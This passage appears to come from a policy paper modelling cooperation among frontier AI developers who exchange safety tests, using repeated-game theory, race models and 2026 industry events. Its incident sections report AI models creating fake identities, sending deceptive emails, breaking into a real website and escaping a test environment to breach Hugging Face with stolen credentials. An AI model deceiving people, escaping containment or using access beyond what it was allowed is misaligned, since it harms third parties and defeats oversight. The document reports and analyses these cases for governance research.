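Safety benefits may also take longer to arrive. More frequent exchanges make punishment come sooner, but not the benefit of preventing an accident through testing. If the accident would happen in three years and the developer's annual discount factor for safety is 0.5, preventing it is now worth an eighth of its eventual value to the developer, whether the developers exchange tests every month or every year.

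## Developers' objectives and the number of developers

A company that plans decades ahead may still have payoffs very different from 4, 3, 1 and 0. Its customers might reward it for testing, or it might believe one skipped test could win it the race. It probably also has several rivals, and doubt about any one of them can stop it cooperating with the rest.

### Testing that pays for itself, and the stag hunt

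A small change to the running example produces a different game. If a developer that tests and shares earns an extra 2 from customers and insurers, whatever its rival does, R rises from 3 to 5 and S from 0 to 2. If it earns the extra 2 only when both developers test, perhaps because the public trusts AI only when every leading company tests it, R rises to 5 but S stays at 0. This second change makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together.

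| Game | T | R | P | S | Lowest λ under full information | Belief threshold at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Testing pays privately | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Any | None |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Any | 0.17 |

If the private benefits of testing are large enough to leave a developer better off whatever its rival does, even a developer that ignores the future will test, and doubt about its rival's patience makes no difference. A smaller private benefit, b < 1, still lowers the full-information threshold to (1 − b)/3 and the belief threshold to (1 − b)(1 − λ)/[λ(2 + b)]. With b = 0.5, the full-information threshold is 1/6, and a developer with λ = 0.5 needs only a 20% chance that its rival will cooperate.

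In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make safety profitable. Askell and colleagues use this to explain why drug companies, which like AI developers gain from speed, don't abandon safety. They expect these incentives to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. A developer also probably benefits more from testing its own models than from sharing what it finds, because customers may value the tests but have little reason to pay it for warning a competitor.

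In the stag hunt, a developer's best reply is to match its rival's choice. A developer with λ = 0 cooperates if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to cooperate, and a more patient developer needs a probability of only (1 − λ)/(2 + 2λ). No developer is certain to defect, so the elimination procedure never starts. Everyone cooperating is an equilibrium no matter how little the developers know about each other's patience.

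In a stag hunt, everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so developers still have to expect each other to cooperate. The elimination can also start again if a developer suspects that its rival has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Doubt about a rival's objectives can therefore end cooperation in a stag hunt even when doubt about its patience would not.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar structure when risk is in a middle range. In one of their examples, the leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. Both firms would gain from a safe pace, but neither can achieve this alone.

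### When defecting may win the race

Suppose now that a developer that defects on a cooperator has a chance w of winning outright. The winner gets 10 in every later round and the loser gets 0, and the loser can no longer punish the winner. If nobody wins, both defect from then on as before. Defecting on a cooperator is worth

4 + λ(1 + 9w)/(1 − λ),

so cooperation under full information requires

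λ ≥ 1/(3 − 9w).

The belief threshold also rises, because a developer that cooperates alone may lose permanently. It becomes

f = [1 − λ(1 − w)]/[2λ(1 − 4w)].

| Chance of winning outright (w) | Lowest λ under full information | Belief threshold at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | None | None |

Patience helps less here because a patient developer also gives more weight to the lasting prize. Once w reaches 2/9, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. Skipping one set of tests will rarely bring a chance of permanent victory that large. Askell and colleagues consider it speculative that AI development has an endpoint, and they point out that companies that enter a market late often do better than the first to enter.

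The size of the prize can also determine which game the players are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W is the size of the prize. Suppose the players are evenly matched, racing alone raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and a racing winner avoids disaster 85% of the time. If W is below about 0.10, holding back is better whatever the other player does. Between 0.10 and 0.39, the game is a stag hunt, and above 0.39 it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Self-interested players can therefore prefer restraint even if they play only once, provided that losing is not too much worse than winning.

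### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models a race that happens only once between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability equal to its own s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams.

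If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. If all capabilities are public, the safety of the leading team depends on its margin over the team in second place, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to full safety, so it takes large risks when a rival is close behind. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
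|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own, if enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill. Adding teams usually increases the risk. However, when teams know only their own capability, with e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

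These teams learn about capability, while Maor and Solan's players learn about patience, so the results do not conflict. The teams also never meet again, so information can't help them sustain an agreement, and the leader can use it to judge how much safety work it can do and still stay ahead. An exchange of tests might reveal both patience and capability. A developer that tests its rival's unreleased model learns how close the rival is, which could encourage both to cut their safety work. Sharing reports of flaws without giving access to the model would reveal less.

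*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the incentives to race. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. In a scenario with three labs, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the best common pace takes 69 months and carries a 6% chance. The racing speed and the 75% are inputs, so these figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

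A racing lab in Gan's scenario accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3%. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this threshold, disregard for harm to the other labs for 0.5, and discounting for 0.25. Perfect patience would lower the threshold only to 7.5%. Patience has little effect in this model because each lab chooses one speed permanently, so no lab can respond to another's restraint by rewarding it later.

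### Harm that falls on every developer

An accident at one company could lead customers to distrust all AI or governments to restrict every developer. Whether such shared harm makes cooperation easier depends on who causes it and who bears it. Suppose skipping tests adds an expected harm of 0.5 per round to the running example. R stays at 3 in each case below, because nobody skips tests when both cooperate.

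| Where the extra harm falls | T | R | P | S | Lowest λ under full information | Belief threshold at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra harm | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Only on the developer that skipped tests | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| On both, and each that skips tests adds 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| On both, and one skipping tests causes all of it | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

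Most of the improvement comes from the lower T, which reflects the harm that a careless developer does to itself. This improvement occurs even if the rival is unharmed. Spreading the harm to both developers helps only if two careless developers are more dangerous than one, because mutual defection then becomes worse. If one careless developer is enough to cause all the harm, a developer that tests alone still suffers it and needs more confidence that its rival will test. With an expected harm of 2 instead of 0.5, that case becomes a stag hunt, while in the other two cases testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

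Several race models assume that neglecting safety harms only the developer that does it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in which an unsafe step advances a company by 1.5 instead of 1, but a failure wipes out everything the company has earned. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover the neglect and refuse to buy. In all three, a careless developer has a reason to reform that does not depend on its rival's patience.

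Incidents from 2026 show how hard it is to tell who bears the harm. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 actions in which models tried to compromise real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and all came from a few connected behaviours. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. In a separate test by Irregular, which works with OpenAI, OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were meant to attack.

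The direct victims were third parties. Both companies may have lost public trust, but the report gives no evidence that either lost customers because of the other's models. The incidents happened during safety tests in which the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so testing can itself cause harm. If this harm lowers a tester's payoff by 0.5 per round, R falls to 2.5 and S to −0.5, and the full-information threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

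The same incidents suggest that developers could raise R by warning each other and learning to contain models better, which would make later exchanges of tests safer. The Irregular case closely resembled one that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, so a prompt warning between the companies might have prevented one of them. OpenAI and Irregular began work on a paper about containing models during tests, and the institute began building controls on internet access.

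### An impatient rival or one with different aims

A developer deciding whether to cooperate needs to know only how likely its rival is to cooperate, but it may have several reasons to doubt that the rival will. Suppose the developer has λ = 0.4, so it cooperates only if that probability is at least 0.75. It is 80% sure that its rival is patient and, independently, 80% sure that the rival couldn't win outright by defecting. It would cooperate if it had only one of these doubts, but together they reduce the probability to at most 0.64, so it defects.

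Maor's main theorem covers only doubts about patience, but a more general theorem in Maor's thesis also allows doubts about payoffs. The general theorem keeps the confidence and doubt conditions and requires mutual defection to be an equilibrium whatever the true payoffs are. It therefore covers uncertainty about whether the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a stag hunt or a race for a lasting prize, but not the possibility that a developer would benefit from testing even if no other developer tested.

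A developer may defect once because it has a short horizon, sees a large prize or distrusts its rival, and each reason calls for a different response. More frequent exchanges raise an impatient rival's λ. If a rival hopes to win outright, they help only if they also shorten its head start enough to reduce w. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A developer that skips tests after losing its lead may therefore be as patient as it was when it cooperated.

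In Maor and Solan's Example 5.4, a developer proves its patience by cooperating alone at the start. This signal can also mislead. Suppose the developer sending it has λ = 0.9 and a 25% chance of winning outright if it later defects on a cooperator. Never cooperating is worth 10 to it, signalling and then cooperating is worth 27, and signalling and then defecting is worth about 29.9, so it will send the signal and then defect. The developer really is patient, but its patience also makes defecting worthwhile.

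### When every rival has to cooperate

Many race models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller countries may be in the race as well. More players make cooperation harder if everyone uses grim trigger, because a single defection by any player ends cooperation for all of them.

Theorem 9.6 in Maor's thesis gives conditions for an equilibrium with any number of players. Each player must be patient enough to cooperate under full information. Whenever a player cooperates, it must assign a high enough probability to *all* the others cooperating, and whenever it defects, a low enough probability to *at least one* of the others cooperating.

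These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. To keep them simple, Maor replaces the exact loss from misplaced trust with an upper bound, 2M, where M is the largest absolute payoff. In the running example M is 4, so the probability threshold for cooperation becomes 8/(8 + G), where G = (3λ − 1)/(1 − λ) is the gain from successful cooperation. At λ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.32, compared with the exact two-player threshold of 0.06.

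The belief threshold can be calculated exactly for several developers if the payoffs take a simple form. Suppose each developer gets 1, plus 3 times the share of its rivals that cooperate, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. With one rival, the payoffs are again 4, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating lowers a developer's payoff by 1 in the opening round whatever the others do, and raises it by 2 in every later round if all the others cooperate. A developer should therefore cooperate if the chance that all the others will is at least (1 − λ)/(2λ), the same threshold as before.

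Five rivals that each cooperate with probability 0.9, independently of one another, all cooperate with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

| Rivals, each 90% likely to cooperate | Chance that all cooperate | Lowest λ that cooperates, exactly | Lowest λ that meets Maor's confidence condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

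The chance that all five rivals cooperate depends heavily on whether their choices are independent. It is 0.9 if they always cooperate or defect together, and 0.5 if no two of them ever defect at the same time.

Maor's condition for defectors is even stricter. It allows an impatient developer with λ = 0.25 to defect only if the developer believes there is less than a 9% chance that at least one rival will cooperate. With five rivals who each cooperate with probability 0.9, that chance is almost 100%. The developer would still defect, because it would lose by bluffing, just as it would against one rival. The theorem therefore does not apply to this example, although an equilibrium may exist.

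In equilibrium, the 0.9 would itself depend on how patient the rivals are. Suppose every λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With one rival, developers at 1/2 or above could cooperate. With two rivals, a cutoff x has to satisfy (1 − x)² ≥ (1 − x)/(2x), which simplifies to

2x(1 − x) ≥ 1.

The left side is never more than 1/2, so nobody cooperates. With three or more rivals, nobody cooperates even if the range of equally likely values extends only slightly below 1/3. If everyone could rule out values below 1/3, all the developers could cooperate, however many there were. A shared lower limit on patience therefore matters more as the number of developers grows.

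Gan also finds that labs race harder when there are more of them. In the same scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If the danger per lab is fixed instead, each lab may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

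### Developers outside the arrangement

An arrangement that needs every developer gives each of them the power to stop it. Some developers could instead cooperate among themselves and punish only one another. Take six developers with the payoffs above:

| Members, out of six | Payoff per round to a member | Payoff per round to a non-member | Lowest λ for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | None |
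| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 3.0 | – | 0.33 |

Two members would each get less than the 1 they would get if nobody cooperated. Three can sustain cooperation if they are very patient, but non-members do better. Members could make staying out less attractive by keeping their findings to themselves, although outsiders would still benefit from the lower risk of accidents. If findings make up half of what a developer gains from others' cooperation, a fourth developer would get 1.8 by joining and 1.9 by staying out. A fifth would get 2.4 by joining and 2.2 by staying out, so the first few members are the hardest to recruit.

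Three companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). His advice could reflect a short planning horizon, different aims or distrust of a body designed by competitors.

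Meta has agreed to some cooperation. On 29 September 2026, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord's internal controls, independent audits and board oversight are all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and expects it not to slow the race. Meta gave up little by signing, so its signature is weak evidence that it would agree to exchange tests if that meant giving up much more.

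Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the model. Rivals can test such a model without permission, which makes part of the exchange unnecessary. But the developer can't recall the copies if a test finds a serious flaw. Gan shows that labs would slow to the best common pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. Releasing a finished model falls well short of such disclosure, since it comes after a delay and the developer may keep its methods private.

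Chinese developers are unlikely to join the planned body, which was inspired by a proposal from Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, for one led by the United States. Many other developers may also stay out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most are probably too small to overtake the leading companies, and members need to worry only about those that could.

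An outsider that might overtake the members shortens the time in which they can benefit from cooperating. If it adds 0.1 to the chance that their exchange ends before the next round, λ falls from 0.86 to 0.76 for a member with r = 0.05 and h = 0.1. The members could still cooperate with λ at 0.76 if they trusted one another. But if their own testing made the outsider more likely to win, they would lose more by cooperating, and patient members would give that loss more weight.

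## Detecting a breach and responding to it

Developers can punish a defector only if they notice the defection. In Maor and Solan's model, players see every defection immediately and punish it forever. AI developers often can't see whether a rival has tested its models properly, and they may not want to punish a defector forever.

### What a rival can hide

Other developers will notice at once if one of them stops sending reports. It is much harder to notice when a developer sends less detailed reports or leaves its strongest model out of them.

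Rivals cannot query a model that a company uses only internally. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause may well be cautious, but it also leaves rivals with less to examine.

Outside evaluators with far better access than any rival can still take months to report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July and appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that these models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's warning threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's public report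 put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it recognised a past acceleration of its own research only afterwards, so a rival could hardly expect to notice one in time.

Shortened tests are also hard to detect. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Outsiders could learn of these lapses because Anthropic published them. Other signs come late and are disputed. According to Constantin's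 *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

A developer can also run the tests and withhold the findings. Zinner reports that Anthropic told METR its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, but a rival can't tell a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that hides a bad result. METR, however, had the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that Anthropic's new risk reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

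### The OpenAI dismissals and contact with METR

Outsiders learn much of what they know about a developer from its staff. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and three of its safety researchers had a dispute over what staff may share. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and that METR published a detailed report in late August.

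By 2 October, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

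OpenAI said the researchers had committed a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly specify what they had done.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

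Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has to be able to protect security details and trade secrets, and an evaluator's access depends on the company trusting its own staff to protect them. But whichever account is correct, employees who are unsure what the rules allow may share less than they could. Rivals would then learn less about OpenAI's conduct, including when it was good.

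### When a breach stays hidden for several rounds

Suppose that a breach comes to light only after k rounds. In the running example, a developer that defects on a cooperator gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − λ) ≥ 4(1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ) + λᵏ/(1 − λ),

which simplifies to

λᵏ ≥ 1/3.

This is the full-information condition with λ replaced by λᵏ. The same replacement makes the belief threshold (1 − λᵏ)/(2λᵏ), because a developer that wrongly trusts its rival now cooperates alone for k rounds.

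| Rounds until a breach is seen (k) | λᵏ when λ = 0.8 | Belief threshold when λ = 0.8 | Lowest λ, full information | Lowest λ, approximate knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 1.41 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

With λ = 0.8 and a delay of four rounds, two developers could still cooperate if they knew each other's patience exactly, since 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 is above the cutoff of 1/3. They could not cooperate if they knew it only approximately, because the cutoff would then be 1/2. With a delay of six rounds, a developer would defect even if it were certain that its rival would cooperate.

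Slow detection can cancel the benefit of frequent exchanges. A developer that values a payoff a year away half as much as the same payoff today has a discount factor λ of about 0.84 between quarterly exchanges. If a breach takes a year to surface, the developer's effective discount factor is 0.84⁴, or about 0.5, the same as with yearly exchanges.

The delay may also be unpredictable. If a developer has a probability d of discovering an ongoing breach in each round, cooperation under full information requires

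λ ≥ 1/(1 + 2d).

With d = 0.5, the lowest λ is 0.5. If nervous employees or heavier redactions reduced d to 0.25, the lowest λ would rise to 0.67. Both calculations assume that a developer can't infer the breach from its own results. That assumption is plausible if the breach is a skipped test that would have found nothing, but less plausible if it is a missing report.

### When a bad sign is a false alarm

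A careful company can also have an accident. Rivals that learned of the Hugging Face break-in could not tell from the incident alone whether OpenAI had neglected its tests or had run difficult tests and been unlucky. Under grim trigger, developers would permanently stop cooperating after any such incident, so bad luck would eventually end cooperation even between companies that had kept their word. With a 10% chance of a false alarm per quarter, cooperation would have a 12% chance of surviving five years.

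Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) explains how a cartel can cope with this problem. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that another firm cheated by producing too much or that demand was weak. When the price falls below a set level, the firms compete for a fixed time and then return to collusion. In equilibrium, no firm cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to go through with them because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences.

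The same approach works in the running example. Suppose that both developers see any bad sign, which appears with probability q in a round when both cooperate and with a higher probability, s, when one defects. After a bad sign, both defect for n rounds and then start again. Let W be the value of cooperating under this rule, over and above the value of defecting forever. Each cooperative round adds 2, and a punishment wipes out a share 1 − λⁿ of W, so

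W = 2 + λW − λq(1 − λⁿ)W.

A developer that defects gains 1 now and raises the probability of punishment by s − q. It therefore cooperates if λ(s − q)(1 − λⁿ)W ≥ 1. Substituting for W gives

λ(1 − λⁿ)(2s − 3q) ≥ 1 − λ.

With λ = 0.8, q = 0.1 and s = 0.5, different lengths of punishment have these effects:

| Rounds of punishment (n) | Deters defection? | Average payoff per round, discounted | Share of rounds with cooperation in the long run |
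|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | – | – |
| 2 | Yes | 2.75 | 83% |
| 4 | Yes | 2.62 | 71% |
| Forever | Yes | 2.43 | 0% |

The best punishment is the shortest one that still deters. If the signs of a breach are too uninformative, even the longest punishment won't deter one. When false alarms occur in 10% of rounds, a breach must raise the probability of a bad sign to at least 27.5% to deter a developer with λ = 0.8. Skipping a test may not raise it that far, since most models that miss a test don't cause a visible accident.

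Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) proves that very patient players can do almost as well as under perfect monitoring if the signals help to identify who deviated, because they can then punish the likely offender with little loss to the group. A report that names the company responsible is therefore more useful as a signal than a general fall in public trust.

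In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that patient players with noisy signals may cooperate less if they receive reports sooner. A player that waits can collect more evidence before deciding whether to punish, so it makes fewer mistakes. Developers might therefore do better to judge one another on a year's test results than to react to every incident. They would have to weigh this benefit against what a dishonest developer could gain during the year.

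In these models, everyone sees the same sign of a breach. In the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel, one member may be the only one to notice that another's warnings have become less useful. If it responds by withholding its own warnings, the other member may see this as an unprovoked breach.

### Why permanent punishment is hard to believe

Grim trigger has another weakness, even when detection is perfect. After a defection, both developers are supposed to accept 1 per round forever, although each could get 3 by cooperating again. If they can talk, one of them will probably suggest returning to cooperation. But a developer that expects quick forgiveness has little reason to cooperate before then. Game theorists call this the problem of renegotiation.

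The developers give up less under a limited punishment. If both defect for one round after a breach and then resume cooperating, the offender gains 1 and later loses 2, which deters a breach if λ is at least 0.5. With two rounds of punishment, the threshold falls to 0.37, close to grim trigger's 0.33. But at the start of even a short punishment, both developers would still prefer to skip it.

Under tit-for-tat, by contrast, each developer copies the other's last move, so a single defection leads the two to take turns exploiting each other. Punishing the breach is then worth 4/(1 − λ²) to the wronged developer, while overlooking it is worth 3/(1 − λ). Overlooking it is better whenever λ is above 1/3, so patient developers have no reason to follow tit-for-tat after a breach.

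One solution is to make the punishment benefit the wronged party. Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989) examines agreements that players would not want to replace after a breach. Under the rule for making amends described earlier, the offender cooperates alone for one round before both resume cooperating. The wronged developer gets 4 in that round instead of the 3 it would get by forgiving at once, so it has no reason to waive the punishment.

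| Response to a breach | Lowest λ that it deters | Result of one false alarm | Who would rather not carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.33 | Cooperation ends | Both developers |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.33 | Each averages about 2 per round | The wronged developer, if λ is above 0.33 |
| One round of mutual defection | 0.50 | One lost round | Both developers |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 0.37 | Two lost rounds | Both developers |
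| Amends by the offender | 0.33 | The accused gets 0 for one round | The offender, if λ is below 0.33 |

An AI developer could make amends by opening its model to a rival's testers for one round without asking for the same access. The developer would refuse if it stood to lose too much. If making amends meant exposing an unreleased model, and S were −2, only a developer with λ of at least 0.6 would agree.

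After its incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). These steps resemble amends in that OpenAI bore the expense, but they did not compensate its rivals. Rivals also can't easily check that the monitoring stays on, and switching it off would free a good deal of computing power.

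### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and July 2025. On 29 July, Anthropic responded to what it considered a breach by revoking OpenAI's access to Claude, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. The news became public on 1 August. OpenAI launched GPT-5 a few days later, and the companies published their joint findings on 27 August.

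Anthropic's stated reason for the decision was that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to build competing products. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing the two companies' models at coding, writing and safety. OpenAI described this as standard industry practice and called the decision disappointing. In *Claude API Controversy*, Crouse (2025) also reports that OpenAI said it used the access for benchmarking and safety improvements.

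The companies disagreed about whether OpenAI's use of Claude was legitimate. Comparing how two models handle dangerous requests can improve safety and also help a company build a better product, so an agreement to share access has to define which uses it allows. Anthropic could probably detect OpenAI's use more easily than it could detect a skipped safety test, because the requests went through its own service.

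Anthropic's response was also much narrower than grim trigger, since it said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both companies said they supported more joint testing when they published their findings, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini hoped it would become a regular practice, according to iAfrica. The companies later came close to agreeing on another round, which they would hardly have discussed if either had been playing grim trigger.

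The episode is weaker evidence of how a developer would punish a breach of safety cooperation. Anthropic was enforcing a commercial contract, and its stated reason did not concern the joint exercise. A company might react more harshly if a rival misused access granted for safety tests, or less harshly if it needed the rival's findings.

### Safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have also published conditions under which a rival's conduct would change their own safeguards. These conditions cover safety measures in general, not just exchanges of tests, and punishment is not their main purpose, but they give rivals some idea of how a developer might respond to a breach.

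OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support the claim that they are. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, but *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying the existing version to its Astra model on 1 September.

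The high standard of proof protects rivals from retaliation over a false alarm. It also makes the clause a weak deterrent, because OpenAI may never be able to confirm what a rival does with an internal model. The promise to remain more protective than the rival limits the punishment further. Suppose that payoffs in the running example change in proportion to how much safety work each developer does, and that OpenAI responds to a breach by keeping a share c of its own. The defector then gets 1 + 3c in every later round, and deterring it requires

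λ ≥ 1/[3(1 − c)].

If OpenAI kept half of its safety work, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.67. If it kept two thirds or more, the threat would deter nobody. This is no reason for OpenAI to drop the limit, since deeper cuts would also endanger the public.

Anthropic once promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, although *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records that an earlier version of its policy included a footnote about a rival passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 the company separated the steps it plans to take alone from more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety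 promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only while it believes it has a significant lead.
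- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place until it can confirm that a rival has behaved badly, while Anthropic's second commitment takes effect only once it can confirm that its rivals have behaved well. Poor monitoring therefore makes OpenAI less likely to relax its safeguards and Anthropic less likely to be bound by the stricter standard. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Because the second commitment requires evidence about all competitors with such models, a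 single secretive developer could prevent it from taking effect.

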